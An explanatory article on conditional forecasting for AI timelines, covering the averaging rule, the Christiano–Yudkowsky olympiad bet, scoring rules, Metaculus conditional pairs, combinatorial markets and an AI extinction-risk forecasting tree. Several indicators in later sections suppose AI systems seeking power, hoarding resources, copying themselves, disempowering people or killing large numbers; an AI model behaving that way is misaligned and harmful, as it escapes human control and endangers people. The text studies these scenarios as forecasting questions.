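# Conditional forecasting questions and conditional trees as signposts for AI timelines

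## What a conditional forecast about AI progress says

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens. Conditional questions about AI usually take the form "if X happens by date T, how likely is Y by date D?" X, the indicator, is a nearer event, such as an AI system passing a hard test within three years. Y, the milestone, is a later and larger event, such as AI being able to do nearly all paid work by 2040. A complete answer gives the probability of the milestone in two branches, one in which the indicator occurs and one in which it does not. An unconditional forecast gives the probability of the milestone without assuming either branch.

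Forecasters use conditional questions in the debate over AI timelines, or estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Well-informed people give very different estimates, and most of the milestones are too far off to show soon who is right. A question that resolves sooner can provide some earlier evidence. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gives an example from climate change. Someone who wants to know whether it will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100 would learn something from the average global temperature in 2040. For AI, the forecasting platform Metaculus uses conditional pairs, which show side by side the forecasts for a later question under each outcome of an earlier one. FRI's researchers combine several indicators into a tree and estimate each one's value of information,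 which is roughly how much a forecaster expects to learn from it.

Two forecasters can agree on how likely an indicator and a milestone are but disagree about how the two are related. Suppose Ann and Ben both give the indicator 50% and the milestone 30%. Ann would move to 50% on the milestone if the indicator occurred and to 10% if it did not. Ben thinks the indicator is irrelevant and would stay at 30% either way. Once the indicator has occurred or its deadline has passed, their forecasts for the milestone will be 20 points apart. Conditional questions reveal this disagreement beforehand. They can also help people whose timelines already differ find out why. Molly Hickman (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, suggests that two such people forecast on each other's indicators to see whether they disagree about how likely an event is or about what it would mean.

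### The two branches and their average

The definition is the ordinary one from probability theory:

P(Y|X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

A forecaster's probability of Y given X is the share of their probability for X that falls on futures in which Y also happens. X does not have to cause Y. A test result, for example, can raise the probability of a milestone because the same underlying progress produces both. McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict their interviewees to causal links.

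The two branches have to fit the unconditional forecast. Weighted by their own probabilities, they average to it:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) + P(not X) × P(Y|not X)

For Ann this is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. So a forecaster who would raise their forecast on seeing the indicator must lower it on not seeing it. The sizes of the two changes are inversely proportional to the probabilities of the branches, so an unlikely indicator can change the forecast a lot if it occurs but only slightly if it doesn't.

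Forecasters' first answers do not always satisfy the rule. Hickman describes an expert who starts at 10% for some outcome, then considers what each branch of a related event would imply and finds that the branches average to 13%. Hickman treats the mismatch as useful because it suggests that thinking about the related event brought up something the expert had left out of the first estimate.

### A forecast about the mathematical olympiad

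Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example of a conditional forecast with nearly all the numbers included. In November 2021, he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put 8% on a gold medal at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, for an AI built before the contest it entered. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano then wrote down in advance how a win would change the probability of transformative AI (TAI) by 2040. TAI usually means AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Christiano regarded a gold medal as substantial evidence and guessed that it might raise the probability from 25% to about 40%.

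The averaging rule gives the missing probability, that of TAI without a gold medal. If 25% = 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × P(TAI|no gold), then P(TAI|no gold) is 21.8/92, or about 23.7%. Counting 1,000 imagined futures in the proportions Christiano gave makes the arithmetic easier to see.

| | TAI by 2040 | No TAI by 2040 | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold by 2025 | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| No gold by 2025 | 218 | 702 | 920 |
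| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

A win raises the forecast by 15 points, while the lack of one lowers it by 1.3. Christiano did not publish the 23.7%, and the three numbers behind it were rough, so the decimal is unreliable. The large difference between the two changes does not depend on that decimal. Anyone who gives an indicator an 8% chance of occurring expects a 92% chance that their forecast will stay close to where it started.

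By the same figures, the disagreement over the medal mattered little for timelines. A forecaster who kept Christiano's estimates for both branches but gave the medal Yudkowsky's 16%, double Christiano's probability, would put transformative AI by 2040 at 26.3%, against Christiano's 25%. If the two men were far apart on timelines, most of the gap must have had other causes.

The win came in July 2025, when IMO coordinators gave a Google DeepMind model 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Willison (2025) noted in a blog post under the same title that an OpenAI model got the same score and, like Google's, failed only on the sixth problem. That problem is usually the hardest, which matters because Christiano had attached a condition to the 40%. If an AI won gold in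 some of the four years but not all, and could not solve the hardest problems, the update would go in the same direction but be "somewhat more limited". The 2025 result therefore implied a figure between 25% and 40%, but Christiano had not said where in that range. Under his forecast, a silver or bronze medal would lead to no update, and this includes the silver-medal standard that Google DeepMind's systems had reached in 2024.

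Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* gives another reason to revise a forecast only modestly. It argues that AI systems could already solve problems as hard as the five they solved in 2025, so the medal showed better reliability rather than a new capability. It adds that the sixth problem was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. An indicator can occur exactly as worded and still be weaker evidence than the forecaster expected when making the conditional forecast.

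The date in the condition also matters. In a comment under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Christiano wrote that a gold medal in 2023 would suggest transformative AI well before 2030. "Gold by 2025" includes both that early win and a win at the last possible contest, so the 40% covers both cases.

### From an event to a question

Before anyone can settle a forecast, someone has to operationalize it by turning a vague event into a yes-or-no question with criteria for settling it. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of "major progress in interpretability by 2030" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI models). With that wording, two people could look at the same research in 2030 and disagree about whether the progress was major, so the finished question has to include criteria for what counts.

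"An AI wins IMO gold" needed careful definition. On the play-money prediction market Manifold, under the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano set out the terms for conceding. The AI had to solve enough problems, with no partial credit, in 4.5 hours for each day's problems. "Built before the IMO" meant that the software and computers existed and that someone had already chosen which version to run. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best.

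Changing the question's wording also changed the probability. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano gave 8%, but he would have said about 10% if the rules had let a system try the 2025 problems until the end of that year, and much more if they had allowed any past olympiad at any time. Traders on the same market argued over whether a new model's gold-level result on the 2024 problems would count if the model had no prior exposure to them. Christiano ruled that by then only the 2025 contest counted. The market later resolved yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

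Christiano's post does not define transformative AI, so two readers could both accept the 40% estimate and still disagree in 2040 about whether transformative AI had arrived.

A question resolves when someone applies its criteria to what happened and declares the answer. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract that forecasters agree to by taking part, so someone who reasonably interpreted them differently may still get a bad score. The platform resolves a question as ambiguous if the facts stay unclear. If the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions turned out to be false, it annuls the question, closing it without a score. It annuls one branch of every conditional question once the indicator has resolved yes or no, so after a gold medal, nobody can test the 23.7% forecast that assumed there would be none.

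### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, rewards exaggeration, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* demonstrates with a fair die. Someone who believes that the chance of a six is one in six, about 17%, can expect a score of 0.72 for saying so and 0.80 for saying 5%.

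A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. In the definition of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief; under a strictly proper rule, every other report has a worse one. Two strictly proper rules dominate forecasting on AI. Both appear here as penalties, so lower is better:

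- Brier score: (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The platform Good Judgment Open uses it.
- Logarithmic score: −log of the probability given to what happened. Metaculus builds its scores on this one, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. By Metaculus' figures, a forecaster who says 99.9% instead of 99% gains an extra 0.009 points when right and loses an extra 2.3 when wrong.

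On the olympiad question, the Brier penalty is 0.85 for Christiano's 8% and 0.71 for Yudkowsky's 16%. The logarithmic penalties, in base 2, are 3.64 and 2.64 bits. The gap is exactly one bit because Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, and it matches the "epistemic credit" Christiano had promised if Yudkowsky won. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit. Neither amount is much evidence of who forecasts better, and Christiano remarked that a larger set of bets would have been better for that purpose.

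Forecasters still do best by reporting their honest conditional probability, even for a branch that will probably be annulled and never scored. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) explains why, building on the work of the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. Let X equal 1 if the indicator occurs and 0 if it does not, define Y likewise for the milestone, and let q be the forecast for the branch in which the indicator occurs. The Brier penalty is X × (Y − q)², which is zero when the indicator does not occur. Its expected value is P(X) times the expected penalty within that branch. Because P(X) does not depend on q, the best q is still the true conditional probability P(Y|X). A low P(X) does, however, reduce the expected penalty for a careless forecast. If the indicator has an 8% chance of occurring, a forecaster who believes 40% but reports 60% adds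 an average of 0.08 × 0.2², or 0.0032, to the Brier penalty.

De Finetti's work also shows that a forecaster who ignores the averaging rule can lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone accepts Christiano's forecasts of 8% for the medal, 25% for transformative AI, and 40% for transformative AI given the medal, but leaves the forecast at 25% if there is no medal, reasoning that its absence is uninformative. The two branches then average to 26.2%, 1.2 points too high. Suppose this person will trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, priced at these probabilities, and that a conditional contract returns its price if the condition fails. An opponent sells them one contract on transformative AI for each branch, at 40 and 25 cents, and buys the unconditional contract from them at 25 cents. The opponent also sells them 0.15 of a contract on the medal, at 8 cents per full contract. The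 forecaster loses 1.2 cents in every outcome. Schervish and colleagues recount de Finetti's proof that when a set of forecasts allows a sure loss of this kind, some rival set has a lower total Brier penalty in every possible outcome.

### Conditional questions and chains of steps

Another kind of argument about timelines multiplies conditional probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the probability that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten events that must all happen and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The list starts with suitable algorithms (60%) and learning faster than humans (40%), includes running costs below $25 an hour (16%), and ends with avoiding wars, pandemics and depressions that would derail progress. Multiplying the ten probabilities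 gives 0.4%.

The multiplication is valid if every step is necessary, but the indicator in a conditional question need not be. In Christiano's case, the chance of both a gold medal and transformative AI is 0.08 × 40% = 3.2%. The other 21.8 points of the 25% forecast come from futures without the medal, so anyone who treated the medal as a required step would mistake 3.2% for the whole forecast.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and that it could mislead by overlooking parallel routes to the same end or by using probabilities that do not really assume the earlier steps. They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover many routes, and that they did adjust the numbers. For instance, they expect chip factories to be built far faster than today, and the risk of war to be higher, in a world on course for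 such AI. The remaining question is whether each step is necessary. Removing the requirement for cheap, capable robots, which they put at 60%, raises the product only to 0.7%. But if any required step fails, the framework gives the milestone zero probability, whereas Christiano's forecast would still have been 23.7% without a gold medal.

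## Conditional pairs and conditional markets on forecasting platforms

Christiano worked alone and published his conditional forecast in a blog post. Forecasting platforms collect conditional forecasts from many people and settle them by fixed rules. Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities and receive scores, while prediction market traders place bets and the market price serves as the forecast.

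### A Metaculus pair from start to finish

Metaculus introduced conditional pairs in February 2023. In the launch announcement, Metaculus (2023) explained the format with an example about search engines, which goes through these steps:

1. Someone picks two existing Metaculus questions. The first, the parent, was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have at least 5% of the search market by March 2024. The second, the child, was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would be below $1 trillion by 2025. Moderators review the pair before it opens.
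2. Forecasters give two probabilities for the child, one for each answer to the parent. The community forecast for Alphabet's decline was 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not.
3. The parent resolves. Suppose that Bing falls short.
4. Metaculus annuls the "if yes" branch, so nobody receives a score for the 56%.
5. The child resolves, and Metaculus scores the "if no" branch like any other yes-or-no question. If Alphabet's value did fall below $1 trillion, the Brier penalty for a forecast of 44% would be 0.31.

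Metaculus suggested looking for pairs in which one event leads to the other, or in which some third factor makes both more likely.

Someone who accepted the community's two conditional forecasts and gave Bing a 10% chance of reaching 5% would, by the averaging rule, put the probability of Alphabet's decline at 45.2%. The community's own forecasts need not follow this rule. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the community prediction is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, and medians can break the rule even when every forecaster obeys it. The parent and child questions also have their own pages, where a different and often much larger group may be forecasting.

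A median can also hide disagreement among forecasters. If half of them think a parent matters greatly and the other half think it is irrelevant, the two medians may suggest a moderate link that few of them believe exists. In March 2023, Metaculus added histograms showing how many people gave each forecast on each branch of a pair.

### Dates and numbers as the child

At first, both questions in a pair had to be yes-or-no questions. Metaculus later allowed the child question to have a date or number as its answer, but the parent still had to be yes-or-no. Its example was the date on which people reach Mars, conditional on whether SpaceX reaches orbit. Forecasters draw a probability distribution for each branch, and the site displays the median of each.

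This format suits AI timelines, where the usual question is when something will happen. The averaging rule still applies to the probability that the milestone arrives before a given date, but not to the median dates. A forecaster therefore cannot find the unconditional median by averaging the two conditional medians, although it must fall between them.

In one early pair of this kind, the parent question was whether a member of the US Congress would introduce legislation limiting the use of large language models before 2024, and the child question was when OpenAI would announce GPT-5. Once the parent closed, Metaculus stopped accepting new forecasts on both branches, although the child was still open. Forecasters therefore could not revise the surviving branch as they learned more about GPT-5.

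Metaculus also ran a tournament for conditional forecasts, the *Conditional Cup* (2023), from October 18, 2023 to the end of 2024. It opened with two pairs and added one each week, for a planned total of about 60. Participants forecast both branches of each pair and competed to become the platform's first conditional forecasting champion. At least three of the pairs concerned AI.

### Bets that return the stake

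A prediction market can offer a bet on the milestone that it cancels if the indicator does not occur. Suppose a trader pays a price c for a contract on Y given X. If X and Y both happen, the contract pays $1. If X happens without Y, it pays nothing. If X does not happen, the trader gets c back. The price is fair when it equals the expected payout:

c = P(X and Y) × $1 + P(not X) × c

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves c × P(X) = P(X and Y), so

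c = P(X and Y) / P(X)

This is the conditional probability P(Y|X). With Christiano's figures, a contract on transformative AI given gold costs 40 cents and has an expected payout of 3.2 cents from winning and 36.8 cents from refunds. Because nearly all of the expected payout is a refund, traders have less incentive to study the question.

*Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) builds a conditional bet on Y given X from two ordinary securities. One pays $1 if X and Y both occur, and the other pays c if X does not occur. Together they cost c, so the buyer is refunded if X does not occur, without any special rule.

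Blockchain markets can use tokens instead. Gnosis' *Developer Guide* describes software that takes a deposit and issues one token for each possible outcome. A trader who deposits a dollar could receive one token that pays $1 if X occurs and another that pays $1 if it does not. The software can then split the first token into one for "X and Y" and one for "X and not Y". To bet on Y given X, the trader exchanges the "X and not Y" token for more "X and Y" tokens. If X does not occur, the "X and Y" tokens are worthless, but the trader gets the dollar back from the "not X" token.

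Manifold users can write a conditional question as an ordinary market with a special resolution rule. The resolution of *Conditional on AI getting at least bronze on the IMO* depended on two other markets, one on a medal of at least bronze and one on gold by 2025. It would resolve yes if an AI won gold, and no if an AI reached bronze but not gold. If no AI reached bronze, it would resolve "N/A", which cancels the trades and returns the play money.

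The price was 80%, with 26 traders. Manifold listed related markets beside it, including one at 82% on gold by the end of 2025 and one at 89% on at least bronze by the same date. An AI that wins gold has also won at least bronze, so the probability of both is the probability of gold. The formula gives 82/89, or about 92%, 12 points above the market's price.

The 80% was even below the unconditional 82%, which is inconsistent because excluding the futures without any medal can only raise the probability of gold. If the markets used the same criteria, a trader could have bought a conditional contract for 80 cents' worth of play money, sold a contract on gold for 82, and kept at least 2 cents in every outcome. Nobody had closed the gap, perhaps because 2 cents of play money was too little reward for the effort.

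### Markets in which traders edit conditional probabilities

Prices in separate markets can be inconsistent in this way because no mechanism links them. Separate markets also have trouble attracting traders. A hundred questions make 4,950 possible pairs, and markets on most of those pairs would rarely have both a buyer and a seller. The economist Robin Hanson calls this the thin market problem. His *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) proposed replacing the separate markets with a single one that covers every combination of answers.

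The market keeps a complete set of probabilities for all the combinations. Traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell, so they never have to wait for someone who wants the opposite bet. Anyone can change a probability. Their reward is the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, which Hanson calls a market scoring rule. In the logarithmic version, a trader who changes P(Y|X) from p to q receives:

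- b × ln(q/p) if X and Y both occur
- b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if X occurs and Y does not
- nothing if X does not occur

The constant b sets how many points are at stake. Suppose b is 100 and the market gives 8% to the gold medal and 25% to transformative AI, treating the two as independent. A trader who agrees with Christiano raises the probability of transformative AI given gold from 25% to 40%. The trader gains 47 points if both happen, loses 22 if an AI wins gold but transformative AI does not arrive by 2040, and breaks even if no AI wins gold. The market maker also raises the unconditional probability of transformative AI from 25% to 26.2%, as the averaging rule requires. The sure loss in de Finetti's argument cannot arise, because the market's prices are always consistent.

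The probability of the gold medal stays at 8%, so someone who knows about economic growth but not about mathematics contests can correct the conditional forecast without changing it. Hanson (2007) proved in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that only the logarithmic rule has this property. Under any other scoring rule, a bet on what would follow from the medal could also change the probability that an AI wins it.

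A sponsor has to fund the market maker, because traders who improve its forecasts make money on average. Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade in between. Hanson also showed that, with logarithmic scoring, covering all the combinations costs the sponsor no more than covering the individual questions.

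The main obstacle is computation, because a hundred yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers, or about 10³⁰, far too many to list. The usual solution is a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which questions depend directly on which others and treats the remaining links as indirect. The program then needs to store numbers only for small clusters of connected questions, but traders can edit a conditional probability only if the network can represent that link.

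Before anyone built such a market at scale, Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009), in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, ran laboratory comparisons of simple markets, two kinds of combinatorial market, and individuals who each reported to a scoring rule on their own. Hanson (2008), in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, concluded that laboratory experiments had confirmed the method was feasible and accurate, at least for spaces of up to millions of numbers.

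### DAGGRE and SciCast

Two public projects then tried the idea on real questions, both funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. DAGGRE (Decomposition-Based Aggregation) covered world events. It ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month (Hanson 2016, *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*).

For roughly its first year, DAGGRE worked like an ordinary market. Users could then assume an answer to one question, see how every other forecast changed, and edit the forecasts under that assumption. *Combo Markets, Live!*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of a user who thought chemical weapons would draw foreign armies into the war in Syria. That user could assume that Syria used chemical weapons and then raise the probability of foreign armies fighting there. DAGGRE gave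 out $3,000 a month in gift cards based on how active users were, and a reader complained in the comments that this rewarded activity rather than accuracy.

SciCast replaced DAGGRE and shifted the focus to science and technology. Hanson's team rebuilt the software to handle ten times as many users and questions. According to *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015), the platform had more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions by early 2015. Users could add new links between questions, but they had to place a minimum bet because each link increased the computation required.

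The team also had to decide how many of a trader's points to hold in reserve. A trader who forecasts both branches of a conditional question makes two bets, and the market will cancel one of them. If the trader could lose 40 points on one branch and 30 on the other, a simple program would reserve 70, although the trader can never lose more than 40. SciCast's software recognized this and reserved only 40, leaving the other 30 free for other trades. The algorithms of Laskey, Sun and colleagues supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated markets with more than 10,000.

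Small payments for activity produced sharp spikes in trading, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. From November 2014 to March 2015, the team rewarded accuracy instead, giving $2,250 in shopping credit to each of the 15 best forecasters and $225 to each of the next 135.

Twardy (2018), in *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets*, counts 130,000 forecasts on 1,200 variables over 540 days on SciCast, a prediction market that is no longer live. On 619 completed questions, the average error was 0.3 without prizes and 0.1 with them, on a scale where 0 is perfect and a coin toss gets 0.5. The prizes may not explain the whole difference, since some questions are easier than others. These figures measure accuracy on individual questions and don't show how accurate the conditional probabilities were, the feature that set SciCast apart.

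### Pairs about AI

On Metaculus, AI questions are linked only if someone has created a conditional pair. McCaslin and colleagues also invite forecasts on the questions from their interviews. The table lists six pairs on AI. Where the answer to the child question is a date, the entries are the community's median forecasts.

| Parent | Child | If yes | If no | Forecasters | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
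| AI wins a coding competition in 2024 | Frontier open-source AI | 20% | 20% | 18 | Parent no, child yes |
| Language model passes a test of autonomous replication before 2025 | Developer pauses training over a dangerous capability | 3% | 1% | 28 | Parent no, child no |
| US bans TikTok or forces its sale | US–China AI treaty | 1% | 5% | 11 | Parent yes, child no |
| Human-machine intelligence parity by 2040 | US restricts computing capacity before 2050 | 30% | 15% | 52 | Both unresolved |
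| US restricts compute before 2026 | Date AI can develop AI software | July 2028 | April 2027 | 12 | Parent no, child unresolved |
| Three AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026 | Date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | May 2030 | April 2028 | 15 | Parent no, child unresolved |

The three finished pairs come from the Conditional Cup. In the one about open-source AI, Metaculus forecasters as a group gave 20% on both branches, so they did not expect the result of the coding competition to change their forecast. The child question then resolved yes, which gave the 20% forecast a poor Brier score of 0.64. That score is little evidence of whether the competition was a useful indicator, because nobody can find out what would have happened if an AI had won.

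The other two finished pairs scored well, with a penalty of 0.0001 each, but both concerned events that forecasters considered very unlikely. One linked a pause in training to whether a language model could pass a test of autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Metaculus forecasters gave a pause a 3% chance if a model passed and a 1% chance otherwise, and the absence of a pause fits both forecasts almost equally well. In the treaty pair, they put a US–China agreement at 5% if the US left TikTok alone and 1% otherwise. Metaculus annulled the 5% branch.

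The pair on human-machine parity reverses the usual order by making the AI milestone the parent and a policy that could come earlier the child. Across 230 predictions, Metaculus forecasters thought US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050 were twice as likely with parity by 2040 as without it. By Bayes' rule, someone who accepts those numbers and learns that the restrictions will happen would double their odds of parity by 2040, moving from a probability of 50% to 67%, for example. Learning this would help forecast timelines only if the restrictions came well before 2040, and the pair does not separate early restrictions from late ones. An early restriction might also slow AI down, so the doubling should not be read as an effect of the policy.

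The standing question on the same restrictions had a community forecast of 39.9%, from 106 forecasters. That figure is inconsistent with the conditional forecasts of 30% and 15%, because their weighted average cannot exceed 30%, whatever the probability of parity. The two groups of forecasters overlap only partly, if at all, and may have forecast at different times. In Hanson's market the program would have corrected one of the numbers automatically, but on Metaculus they can stay inconsistent indefinitely.

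In the two pairs with dates, forecasters expected milestones to come later if there was restraint. Metaculus forecasters expected AI that can develop AI software to arrive in July 2028 if the US restricted compute before 2026, 15 months later than the April 2027 date they gave if it did not. Only 12 people made forecasts, so one or two more could change that gap noticeably. The US did not restrict compute in time, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast. The April 2027 forecast has not yet been resolved.

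Metaculus forecasters gave a median AGI date of May 2030 if three AI labs constrained their models' capabilities before 2026, and April 2028 if they did not, a difference of 25 months. The parent question, on whether three labs would do this, resolved no. From then on, the "if no" branch was equivalent to Metaculus's standing question on the date of AGI, because its condition had become a fact.

Their answers were far apart. In early June 2026 the standing question, with about 1,900 forecasters, had an estimate of November 2032, according to the list of related questions under Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans*. By July the estimate on Metaculus had moved to November 2030, still 31 months later than the surviving branch. If this pair closed along with its parent, as the GPT-5 pair did, its 15 forecasters had no chance to revise their estimates. People who choose to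 forecast on a pair about labs holding back may also expect AGI sooner than most. Either way, who forecast and when affected the estimates more than the condition did. The 25-month difference between the branches came from the same small group, so it is a better guide to what forecasters thought of the indicator than either date alone.

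## Building a conditional tree from interviews

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts which events would change their minds and turned the answers into new forecasting questions, whereas a conditional pair joins two questions that a platform's users have already written. They arranged the best of the new questions in a conditional tree, which shows several indicators in date order and a probability for the final outcome at the end of every path. McCaslin and colleagues did most of this work between May 2022 and October 2023, ran one more survey in early 2024, and published the results that August.

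The final outcome in their tree, the ultimate question, was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. They did not ask when artificial general intelligence would arrive, so none of their numbers is a timeline forecast, but forecasters can use the same method for any distant outcome.

### The interviews

The researchers interviewed 24 people individually for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, generalists with proven records of accurate short-range forecasts. The researchers planned to cover long and short timelines, and high and low estimates of the risk. But FRI's funders and contacts recommended the experts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, while only one put it below 1%. The researchers chose the three superforecasters,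 whose estimates were below 10%, to add some balance. They did not ask directly about timelines, though people who saw a high risk generally seemed to expect faster progress.

A typical interview went as follows:

1. The interviewer explained conditional trees and offered $1,000 if a question from the interview turned out to be among the most valuable.
2. The interviewee estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and described the main forces behind it.
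3. The interviewee brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely.
4. The interviewee chose the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new probability of extinction assuming that it happened.
5. The interviewer drew the result on a shared screen, and the two of them repeated steps 3 and 4 for two later dates, by default 2050 and 2070.

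A single interview therefore produced one path of increasingly bad news, not a full tree. If an interviewee started with a very high probability of extinction, the interviewer sometimes asked for reassuring events instead. On average, an event multiplied the interviewee's probability by 1.89.

The 10% minimum could apply to an event's probability given the previous event, so a path of three events could have a probability as low as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The interviewers also did not ask how likely each event was, and later wished they had. Without that probability, they could not use the averaging rule to calculate the forecast for the branch in which the event does not happen.

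### From interview notes to a shortlist

FRI's staff turned the interviewees' events into questions that could be resolved. One interviewee's event for 2030 was the development of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a term from Joe Carlsmith, who has written on the risks of power-seeking AI. The finished question is whether Carlsmith will report at least 90% confidence by 2030 that such a system exists, with a panel of experts as a fallback. This makes the question easy to settle, but the answer now depends partly on how much evidence Carlsmith needs to be convinced.

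The writers drafted several versions of each question. They looked for cases where a question would resolve yes without the intended event happening, or no even though it had happened, and they moved thresholds when one answer looked nearly certain. They ended up with 75 questions.

A careful forecast took about 20 minutes per question, so all 75 would have taken each forecaster 25 hours. The team therefore screened the questions first. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, estimating the probability of the indicator and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The experts had less time, so five FRI staff members or collaborators who knew their views well ranked the questions for them. The shortlist had 13 questions: 11 from the interviews and two popular ones from Metaculus. To check the screening, the team picked two of the 11 at random from questions that had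 ranked in the bottom half.

In the longer survey, the eight superforecasters answered all 13 questions. Eleven experts each answered three or six questions chosen at random, which gave four to six expert answers per question. The survey software checked whether each forecaster's answers were consistent. For example, someone who gives extinction a 1% chance cannot also give an indicator a 50% chance and extinction a 4% chance if the indicator occurs, because those answers imply a 2% chance that both happen. Forecasters often made this mistake at first, and the software asked them to revise. The average forecast of extinction was about 17% among the experts and 0.25% among the superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues used the answers to calculate each indicator's value of information.

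### Sixteen scenarios

Forecasts on single indicators do not add up to a tree, because they do not show how the indicators overlap. Between February and May 2024, the team therefore asked the superforecasters about four highly rated indicators in combination:

- By 2030, AI systems keep large numbers of people from voting, moving freely, or using their money.
- By 2030, a panel of experts judges that pathogens able to cause extinction are possible and will soon be cheap and practical to make.
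- By 2050, AI kills more than a million people without any human intending it, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat.
- By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for example by hoarding resources or copying itself.

Four yes-or-no indicators have 16 possible combinations of answers. Seven superforecasters each estimated the probability of every combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The probabilities of the 16 combinations had to add up to 100%. A spreadsheet then applied the averaging rule, with 16 branches instead of two, to show each person the unconditional probability of extinction that their answers implied.

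Once the 16 rows are complete, one can calculate any smaller tree from them. For the branch in which the pathogen and mass-death indicators both occur, one adds the probabilities of the four scenarios that contain both and averages their extinction forecasts, weighted by probability.

That branch had a probability of 2.82%, and in it the risk of extinction rose 6.6-fold, from 0.94% to 6.21%. If neither of the two indicators occurred, the risk roughly halved. The 2.82% branch accounted for about a fifth of the total risk (0.18 of the 0.94 percentage points), so these forecasters placed most of the risk on paths where at least one of the two indicators did not occur. In the full tree, the risk was 10.7 times the starting figure if all four indicators occurred and 0.3 times if none did.

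The tree depends heavily on a few people. The starting figure of 0.94% is almost four times the average from the main survey, because two of the seven had raised their forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through scenarios may have changed their minds.

Averaging can also inflate the total, because the team averaged the probabilities of the scenarios and the extinction forecasts separately. Suppose one forecaster gives a scenario a 1% chance and extinction within it a 20% chance, while another gives the scenario 9% and extinction within it 0%. The scenario then contributes 0.2% to the first forecaster's total risk and nothing to the second's, an average of 0.1%. Multiplying the average scenario probability (5%) by the average extinction forecast (10%) gives 0.5%.

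### The same questions on Metaculus

When the report came out, McCaslin and colleagues also opened a Metaculus series containing the ultimate question, four indicators, and a conditional pair for each indicator. The Metaculus user lbiii (2024) posted the ultimate question as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* On Metaculus, 76 people forecast on it, and the community forecast was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.25% and the experts' 17%.

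The series leaves out the pathogen indicator and includes one on revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. Three of the four indicators allow a comparison with the study: Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two* (2024) and *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*.

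| Indicator | Superforecasters | Experts | Metaculus (forecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI restricts many people's voting, movement or money by 2030 | 16% | 37% | 7.9% (16) |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 33% | 17% | 40% (29) |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 38% | 54% | 70% (12) |

None of these groups is large, and the Metaculus forecast on revenue had moved by 20 points within a week. Forecasts for the fourth indicator are not comparable because its meaning changed. In the study, it required both a million deaths and a poor response, and the superforecasters gave it a 6% chance. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) assumes the deaths and covers only whether the response will be insufficient, which the community forecast put at 69%.

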